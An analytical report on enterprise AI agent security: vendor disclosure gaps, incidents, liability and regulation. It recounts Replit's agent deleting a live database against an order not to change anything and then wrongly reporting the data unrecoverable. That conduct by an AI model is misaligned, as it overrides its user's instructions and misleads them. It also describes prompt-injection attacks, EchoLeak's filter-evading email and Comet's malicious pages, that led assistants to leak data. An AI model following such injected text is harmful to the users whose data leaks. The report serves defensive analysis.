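As with SQL injection, companies can identify the dangerous practice, which is letting a model read untrusted text and then act with broad authority. Since 2025, published designs have let them avoid it for many tasks, including sorting CVs and sending a schedule to a named colleague. A company that uses an unrestricted agent for those tasks is choosing convenience over an existing, safer method. For open-ended jobs, such as acting on whatever arrives in a mailbox, no known design offers both full function and reliable protection,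 so the company has to accept the risk, narrow the job or leave it to people.

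## Agents inside companies: deployment records and incidents

To narrow an agent's job, a company needs to know what limits the vendor has built in and how the agent performed in tests. Vendors publish plenty about what their agents can do but much less about limits and tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the public information available on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

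### What vendors document

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 products and kept the 30 that could do a range of tasks with little supervision, change files or other systems, and run without the customer having to program them. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent, five mainly operate a web browser or a whole computer, and 13 are platforms on which companies build agents for work such as sales or IT support. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of public information about each product and gave the makers four weeks to correct the findings.

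| What the makers documented | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A scheme for outsiders to report flaws | 18 |
| A sandbox, which isolates the agent from other systems | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

For 25 of the 30 products, the makers had published no results from their own safety tests. Eight of the 45 items listed for each product concerned safety. Across all the products, 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%) were empty. The empty share was 66% for the platforms sold to companies and 44% for chat assistants.

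Makers often publish tests of a product's language model but not of the product itself. These tests can mislead buyers, as the uneven results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

A maker with an empty entry may still have tested its product. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and some makers may show their results only to business customers. Makers of only four products sent substantive comments. Still, a buyer comparing two agents from public documents is in much the same position as Anderson's buyer of used cars. Security certificates don't help much. All but five of the products had some documented compliance standard, but these standards mostly cover how a company handles data, and MOVEit had certificates too. HubSpot, which sells an agent platform called Breeze, says that an outside firm tried to break into it, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

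A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found ample information on what agents could do but little on safety. The second index covers fewer products, chosen by different rules, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure improved.

### The settings that customers start with

Many customers keep a product's default settings, so the defaults matter more than the options. According to Staufer and colleagues, three command-line agents for developers ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Two others, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give the user no easy way to step in once a task has started.

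On the platforms sold to companies, people are closely involved in building an agent but much less once it is running. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. On six platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent that acts with no person involved. If the agent reads mail from outside the company, a stranger can start it at any time, as often as the mail system allows.

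Builder platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce generally offer protections as optional modules that the customer must switch on. Seven of the 13 company platforms have documented options like these but no documented sandbox. Four products that act on their own had no documented way to stop them, and some platforms let a customer stop its agents only all at once. A manager who suspects one agent out of 40 would then have to stop the other 39 too, and so has good reason to delay.

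These records describe the products, not how customers set them up. Researchers found default passwords by scanning the internet, but an external scan can't show which mailboxes and databases an agent is allowed to open. Finding that out would require logs from inside many companies, like Qualys's patching records. In EMA's survey, a third of companies said they limited agents to the access each task required, but the survey is a rough substitute for logs because it relies on self-reports.

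### EchoLeak and Comet

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could read the email alongside internal documents and produce an answer that passed confidential information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

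Aim had told Microsoft about the flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May. Customers had nothing to install, so there was none of the slow patching that follows most disclosures. Microsoft said it knew of no customer who had suffered harm. That statement is better evidence than a customer's would be, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its records, but outsiders can't check it.

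Microsoft knew about this type of bug well before 2025. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had reported a similar way to extract data from Copilot in early 2024, and Microsoft had fixed it. Copilot also had a filter meant to catch injected instructions, but Aim worded its email to get past it. Each fix blocked one method of attack, but Copilot kept reading outsiders' mail together with company files because much of its value to customers depends on that.

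Staufer and colleagues report that researchers found comparable flaws in Perplexity's Comet in 2025. Comet could follow commands on a malicious web page, and a specially made link could extract data from services the user had connected. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, so it also knew about this type of bug. Staufer and colleagues found no safety results or outside testing for Comet itself.

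### A deleted database at Replit

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building a program with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin recovered it.

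Lemkin lost time, but the people in the database apparently lost nothing. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and said the company was introducing automatic separation of test databases from live ones. Programmers have kept the two apart for decades, so Replit could have shipped that default from the start. It would have kept the live records out of the model's reach even if the model failed to follow Lemkin's order to stop.

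### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It may be the largest financial theft ever. Binance published an initial report on 3 November. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) summarise it.

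The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's cryptocurrency wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets and what each person did.

In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a fake company arranged several interviews, including a virtual meeting with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

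Nine days later they used the second developer's computer and the first developer's stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of the wallets. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes and were still taking other currencies nearly four hours after the first theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI tool was the only new element, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He lists the rest as familiar methods: a poisoned developer tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. He says none of these needed a language model. However, Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened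 Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that Binance called the approach to its engineer more advanced and deceptive than earlier ones.

Both have an interest in their version. A company looks less careless if its attackers were unusually skilled, and Segal's company sells software for spotting suspicious activity in video calls. On the interview, the evidence favours Segal. Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX told Reuters that experts and officials had warned for years about North Korean hackers posing as employers. But a new element may not have been decisive, because the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the two developers some other way, perhaps more slowly.

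It is also unclear whether the theft involved prompt injection. Attackers who control an employee's computer can give an AI tool instructions as if they were the employee, so they may not need to hide instructions in a document for it to read. In that case, a model more resistant to injection would have made no difference, but a tool without access to the wallet developers' systems would have been useless to the attackers.

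Binance bore most of the loss. By 3 November it and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion (45%) of the stolen assets. The day after the theft, Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover everything, and by 31 October it said it had replaced 90% of what was missing (Binance, 2026). The money came from its emergency fund for users, part of another insurance fund and its own treasury. *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) reports that users had their money back by early December and that the emergency fund held only about $500 million.

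Customers still lost access when Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals. In early November, the company was aiming to restore withdrawals of six currencies by the 13th, according to *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* (Smith, 2026).

Externalities explain little about this theft, because Binance deployed the tool and paid for nearly all the damage. It had a strong reason to protect the wallets but still left a path to them. Its managers may have underestimated the risk, or nobody may have worked out what an attacker could reach by using one engineer's computer together with the AI tool.

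### Which incidents become public

Known incidents are a poor sample of what goes wrong. Binance could hardly have hidden its loss, because anyone can watch transfers on a public blockchain. Lemkin described his trouble with Replit online as it happened. Aim had a commercial reason to publicise EchoLeak, since it sold protection for AI systems. A company whose agent forwards a price list to a competitor may never notice, and if it does, it may have no duty to tell anyone.

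Products that researchers can easily examine attract more reports. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents they studied, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Comet. Suppose a browser agent that anyone can download has 10 flaws, and researchers publish eight of them. A company platform has 20 flaws, but few researchers have access to it, and they publish two. A count of published flaws would make the browser agent look four times as bad, even though it has half as many flaws.

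Some incident lists draw on news coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with computer-written summaries. One entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* (2026), is based on an article about criminals using AI to find flaws in cryptocurrency platforms, and mentions a $285 million theft from a platform called Drift. Counting such entries would not help a reader judge companies' own agents, because the attackers were the ones using AI.

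The attackers got in that autumn through the computer of the engineer who took the fake coding test. Landymore's headline attributes the attack to "vibe coding", meaning programming by telling an AI what to build, because the engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool. That earlier infection did expose the wallet team, but Binance dealt with it.

Employees may also keep quiet about incidents. Segal points out that someone who runs a malicious file during a job interview has to admit to job-hunting on a company laptop to report it. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. The same promise would help with agents, since an employee who approved an agent's harmful action has a similar reason to say nothing.

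### The normalization of deviance

When few incidents become public, companies can wrongly conclude that their agents are safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses a December 2025 essay in which Rehberger makes this argument. He writes that vendors and their customers confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". They let agents act on untrusted text, it usually goes well, and they gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time".

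He took the idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. Engineers had found heat damage to seals on several earlier flights. Because the shuttle had come home safely each time, they came to treat some damage as normal, and managers overrode engineers who objected to launching in the cold.

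Twenty-four earlier flights had ended without disaster, but that was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of all 24 succeeding would have been more than a third. An agent's record can be even more misleading, because the number of attacks can change from year to year. At GPT-6 Astra's attack success rate of 0.21% per attempt, a company that is attacked 10 times in a year has a 98% chance of no successful attack. If it is attacked 1,000 times the next year, the chance of at least one success is 88%, even though the agent is no less secure.

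Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed the safety rules, reviewing the damage and formally accepting it as a risk before each launch, though people often retell her account as one of rule-breaking. Written risk acceptances therefore give no protection if each one relies mainly on the last safe outcome as evidence.

Events in 2026 support Rehberger only in part. The index shows agents running without human checks, but it is a single snapshot, so it can't show that companies relaxed their standards because nothing had gone wrong. Binance seems to have given an internal tool more access than was safe, but it had not had a quiet year, since it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats. In surveys, most companies said they had delayed agents over security or data risks. Models also became much harder to hijack during the year, so some of the extra trust was justified. Rehberger's argument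 applies to a company that widens an agent's access because last year was quiet, but much less to one that does so after skilled testers have failed to hijack the agent.

Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, asks whether anyone will care about it without a headline example of it causing real economic harm. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak with no known victim, and Replit changed its product after an incident that did little damage, so vendors do repair specific faults without a disaster. They have been slower to limit what agents can reach, which is the larger risk.

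Binance's loss made headlines, but it may not settle Willison's question, because the AI tool was one step in a long attack and the customers got their money back. Reuters reported that Binance promised more spending on AI-enabled detection and a fund for security research in response. Five weeks later, it was too early to tell whether other companies had cut back what their own internal tools could reach.

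### Advice from six agencies

Before the Binance theft, governments had issued only advice. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, written with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies tell organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, TechInformed reports. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data and only then allow more autonomy.

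It concentrates on systems in which several agents work together, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Such systems make access harder to judge. For example, one agent might read a company's incoming mail but be unable to send anything, while another sends payments but can't read the mail. Each looks safe alone, but if the first can pass messages to the second, a hidden instruction in an email may lead to a payment.

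The advice on access matches the recommendations from Choi's model and from research on safer designs. It should apply to systems such as Binance's wallets, including tools that only employees use. But the advice is hard to follow with products whose makers document few limits.

A company that starts small and expands later must also decide when it has seen enough to expand. Six months of sorting harmless requests is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a determined attacker, particularly if none has tried. A company that moves its agent on to customer records because those months went well is making the inference that Rehberger warns about. It would learn more by hiring someone to attack the agent on a test system, with the new access in place, before it decides.

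## Comparing agents with the earlier cases

A company can hire people to attack its own agent, but nobody can run a ten-year trial of how thousands of companies behave, so the earlier cases are the nearest substitute. Four conditions probably explain much of why some flaws faded quickly and others lasted for decades.

| Case | Does a complete fix exist? | Who can change the default for everyone? | Who bears the loss? | Can buyers see the flaw? | How long did change take after the harm was known? |
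|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Yes for values; table and column names need a list of permitted names | Nobody, though the makers of a framework can for its users | Companies running the software, and people whose data it holds | Not until someone publishes it | More than 10 years, and still incomplete |
| Default passwords | Yes | No single maker, but a law can bind every seller in a country | Mostly strangers whose websites the devices attack | Rarely | 3 years from Mirai to California's law, more than 7 to the UK's |
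| Office macros | Yes, for files from the internet | Microsoft | Companies that attackers hit, and their customers | Yes | 27 years, then about one more for the attacks to nearly vanish |
| Unpatched software | Yes, once a patch exists | The vendor if it installs updates itself, otherwise each customer | Companies running the software, and people whose data it holds | Yes, if the flaw has a CVE number | No lasting improvement; repairs slowed in 2025 |
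| Card fraud | For counterfeit cards, but not for online fraud | Card networks | Usually banks, then from 2015 whichever side lacked chips | Yes, a terminal either reads chips or doesn't | 3 to 4 years from announcement to rule, then 7 to reach nearly 90% of payments |
| AI agents | No, except by narrowing the job | Vendors for an agent's built-in behaviour, each deployer for its access | Deployers or outsiders, depending on the job | The type of flaw, but rarely how well a product resists it | 4 years so far |

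Agents get a "no" in the first column because a model that reads outsiders' text may still follow instructions in it. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, includes attacks that work on leading models from every provider. A deployer can make a narrow job such as scoring CVs much safer, but only by removing abilities that other jobs need.

Vendors and deployers share control over an agent's default settings. The vendor decides how the agent behaves when a customer first switches it on, and three companies supply the models behind most deployments. But only the deployer decides which mailboxes and databases the agent can open. The owners of systems that agents visit also have some control. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase moved to block outside agents from operating its customers' accounts directly, as Faridi (2026) reports in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External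 AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*.

Who bears the loss depends on what the agent does. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production databases of PocketOS, the company using it. If a recruiting agent leaks CVs, the applicants suffer instead.

Buyers of agents know more than MOVEit's customers did, because prompt injection is public knowledge. They still can't easily compare products, since the makers of 25 of the 30 agents in the 2025 index had published no results from their own safety tests.

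The four years in the last column count from 2022, when prompt injection got its name. They aren't strictly comparable with the other entries, because no publicly known prompt injection attack has yet done damage on the scale of Mirai or MOVEit.

### Agents repeat SQL injection

David C writes that companies are on course to build generative AI into most applications. He warns that if developers don't account for prompt injection, a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused may follow.

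About ten years passed between the first description of SQL injection and the mass attacks that used it. If prompt injection follows the same schedule, its worst years would come in the 2030s. Companies are also giving attackers more to exploit. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied their access rules consistently.

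The comparison is weaker on how a flaw would spread and be fixed. An unsafe database command stayed in a website until someone rewrote that site's code, whereas a vendor can replace the model beneath thousands of agents in a day. If 10,000 companies ran agents on the same model and each received 100 malicious emails a year, attackers would succeed 37,700 times at the 3.77% rate that OpenAI measured before GPT-6 Astra, and 2,100 times at Astra's 0.21%. The deployers would not have to rewrite anything to get that improvement. But a new attack that worked 5% of the time would succeed 50,000 times, also without any change by the deployers.

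SQL injection became rarer on websites because framework makers could build in prepared statements. They have no equally complete fix to build in for agents, so breaches could go on for longer than a decade.

Two or three years without a wave of breaches would be weak evidence against David C's warning, since SQL injection went ten years without one. Safer defaults that arrived before the breaches would be much stronger evidence. If the share of organisations that give agents too much access fell from 74% to below 30% by the end of 2029, with no wave of breaches to prompt it, companies would have learned without repeating the pattern.

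### Vendors change the defaults, as Microsoft did

Anthropic has already changed an important default in Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most paid plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones.

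Before the change, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the automated check blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught six commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers weren't protecting their own systems, so the gap may be narrower in real work, but it is wide enough that some of it would probably remain.

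Microsoft took 27 years to replace its macro warning, while Anthropic replaced its approval requests about 18 months after Claude Code first appeared. Commercial incentives probably contributed to the difference. Blocking macros stopped Microsoft customers' spreadsheets from working, but Anthropic reports that business customers who use its new mode complete about 25% more code changes.

That commercial reason is also why the prediction may fail. Vendors will adopt a default that saves customers time, but one that stopped an agent from sending email after it had read a stranger's message would slow customers down and bring the kind of complaints that made Microsoft pause in July 2022. Anthropic also made the change opt-in for enterprise customers at first, so that their administrators could review it.

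The new default is also a weaker kind of protection than the macro block. Office blocks every macro in a labelled file, whatever the macro does. Anthropic's check is a model that judges each action, and Anthropic says the check does not eliminate risk. In an outside test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models using the check. Without it, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of the protection. The test also covered only 72 scenarios. If one scenario in 25 were vulnerable, a random sample of 72 would contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time.

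The 2025 index of agents provides a baseline for testing this prediction. It found a documented sandbox for nine of its 30 products. If a similar index at the end of 2028 finds one for fewer than half of its products, and vendors still sell protections as modules that customers must switch on, then vendors will have changed the defaults mainly where the safer setting is also convenient.

### Someone assigns the loss, as with payment cards

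Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports that the three banks have told customers they could have to pay for an agent's mistakes, while tightening the rules for outside access to accounts. This resembles the old British treatment of disputed withdrawals more than the 2015 chip rule. Customers choose the agent but can't inspect it, and a bank that never pays has less reason to get better at detecting hijacked agents.

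*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about every party that could reduce a harm but never pays for the damage. It adds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately assigned liability for agents' failures.

Lawmakers may soon make more companies liable for harm caused by AI. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the EU's revised product liability rules will also cover companies that sell an agent under their own brand, but won't make them liable for lost money. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring back separate AI liability rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). In the US, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that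 people misuse.

Reports differ on whether insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) says that insurers are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), says insurers are removing AI cover faster than they add it. She benefits if underwriters worry about AI, because her new company aims to supply them with evidence about its risks. But the two accounts could both be right, because the first concerns cyber policies and exclusions have spread in other kinds. The standard clause that lets US insurers exclude generative AI is for general liability policies. According to Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026), the clause applies to any system able to generate text, images or code, which would include almost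 every agent. Lyons expects insurers to do what they did with hacking about 20 years ago, when they excluded it from ordinary policies and then sold separate cyber cover.

Proof is the main obstacle. The record of every card payment showed whether someone had used a chip. With an agent, the best record may be in the logs of the company the customer is claiming against, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out. That paper proposes that the provider set aside a deposit, promise that its agent won't do certain things, and send the customer a signed record of each action. The provider would also post a digital fingerprint of the records on a public ledger, so that it couldn't alter them without detection. The deposit would pay out if the agent did any of those things. The scheme could establish what an agent did, but it covers only the promises a provider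 is willing to make.

According to Claims Journal, most cyber policies assume a specific security event such as a break-in. An agent can do damage using access that the company gave it, which also makes insurance claims more difficult.

The card comparison will have failed if, by the end of 2029, no law, leading court ruling or common contract makes payment depend on a specific safeguard, and vendors' standard terms still limit their liability to about a year's fees.

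### Companies hold back because they pay

Shared passwords survived partly because the owner of a hijacked camera lost little. Many deployers of agents have far more to lose. Binance covered its customers' losses from its own funds. IBM (2026) puts the average loss from a prompt injection attack on an organisation's AI at $5.89 million, compared with a record average of about $5 million for data breaches in general. By the logic of Choi's deployment paradox, managers who expect losses like these might keep agents away from important systems even if no regulator requires it.

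The same model suggests that such restraint would be modest and temporary. If a healthcare company's readiness is 4 and λ, the severity of a breach, is 2 (Choi's illustrative figure for that industry), its best level of deployment falls from 3.5 to 3 as the AI's capability rises from 0.5 to 2, but reaches 5 by capability 8. If λ is 1 or less, better AI never reduces deployment. That includes companies whose breaches mostly harm other people, where restraint would matter most to outsiders.

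The prediction also assumes that managers decide whether to deploy agents. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), employees' use of AI that their company hasn't approved tripled to 45%. An employee who connects a personal AI assistant to a work mailbox has deployed an agent on the company's behalf, probably without weighing the company's losses.

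Where managers do decide, many have not restricted access. About one in five organisations in IBM's research reported an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Without the same figure for organisations that had no breach, it is unclear whether missing controls caused the breaches, but the prospect of a large loss had not led these organisations to install them. JPMorgan's block isn't much evidence of self-restraint either, because it applies to other people's agents.

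If expected losses restrain companies, then hospitals and banks should give agents less access to customers' records than retailers do, or control that access better. Surveys that found no such difference by the end of 2028 would count against the prediction.

### Which interventions carry over

The macro comparison fits agents that companies buy ready-made, and the SQL comparison fits agents they build themselves, so the most useful intervention may differ between the two. The interventions below are ordered by how well each worked in the earlier cases and how much that success depended on a complete fix.

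| Rank | Intervention | Earlier record | Prospects for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secure defaults set by vendors | Macro attacks nearly vanished within about a year | A few vendors can act fast, but can't decide what each company connects |
| 2 | A ban on one named practice | Laws probably helped to remove shared passwords from new devices | Good if lawmakers can name a practice that inspectors can see |
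| 3 | Reassigned losses | Shops and banks adopted chips, but total fraud didn't fall | Limited until both sides can prove what an agent did |
| 4 | Disclosure duties | Breach laws cut identity theft by about 6% | Could help buyers compare products |
| 5 | Deadlines | Uncertain effect on agencies, little lasting effect on private firms | Few, because no patch removes the flaw |
| 6 | Advice and voluntary pledges | Little measurable effect | Useful mainly as a draft for a rule |

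The password-storage experiments support the case for defaults, as macros do. Developers who had a secure function available didn't use it when nobody asked for security, because it was optional.

The second and third places are close. The card rule changed behaviour more clearly than the password bans did, and its effect is easier to measure. But it depended on a specific practice, the use of a chip, and it worked between banks and shops that could identify each other. Applicants whose files leak may never learn which agent was responsible. A ban protects them without requiring them to trace the leak and sue.

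Deadlines would rank higher for ordinary software, because a company can install a patch by a certain date. With EchoLeak, customers had nothing to install. A deadline could still help with abandoned agents, for example by requiring a company to revoke an agent's credentials within a week of ending a pilot.

Even good advice ranks last. The May 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners warns against broad access, but a manager and an inspector could disagree in good faith about what "broad" means.

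### A rule that an inspector could check

The UK could write a simple password rule because a device that follows it no longer has the flaw. Prompt injection can't be regulated this way. A law that required agents never to follow an injected instruction would ban every agent that reads outsiders' text. If the law instead set a maximum success rate for attacks, whether an agent passed would depend on whose attacks the inspector used and how many attempts they allowed, as the very different published rates for GPT-6 Astra show.

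Lawmakers could instead ban a combination of permissions. The principle that David C recommends, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is reading, could become a short list. Once an agent has read text from outside the company, ordinary program code would have to stop it, for the rest of that task, from doing any of the following:

- sending company data to an address that isn't already on file
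- making a payment
- deleting records
- changing who has access to a system

A company could allow exceptions in advance by naming particular recipients or actions, but not by asking a busy employee to click "approve".

An inspector could test this without inventing a clever attack. The inspector would email the agent, log in as its user, and openly tell it to forward a dummy file to a new address. If the agent sends the file, the product fails. This tests the code around the model, so the result doesn't depend on how easily the model can be tricked.

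The rule could also require records. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests making an agent's provider responsible for actions outside the agreed scope, for missing logs and for ignoring a withdrawn permission. Together with the ban, that would give courts and insurers a way to decide who pays, much like the chip. The vendor would pay if the block failed, and the deployer would pay if it had switched the block off.

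Such a rule would be new in Europe. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the duties in the EU's AI Act that might cover misuse of agents address traditional product and security risks, not the particular ways attackers can exploit agents.

The ban would prevent agents from doing some useful work. A dental practice's agent could no longer send an X-ray to a patient who wrote from a new address, so a receptionist would have to do it. The ban would also miss some attacks. An attacker could still plant false information in a message that the agent is allowed to send. The ban might not have stopped the Binance thieves either, because they were working from an engineer's own computer and may not have needed to send the AI tool any outside text.
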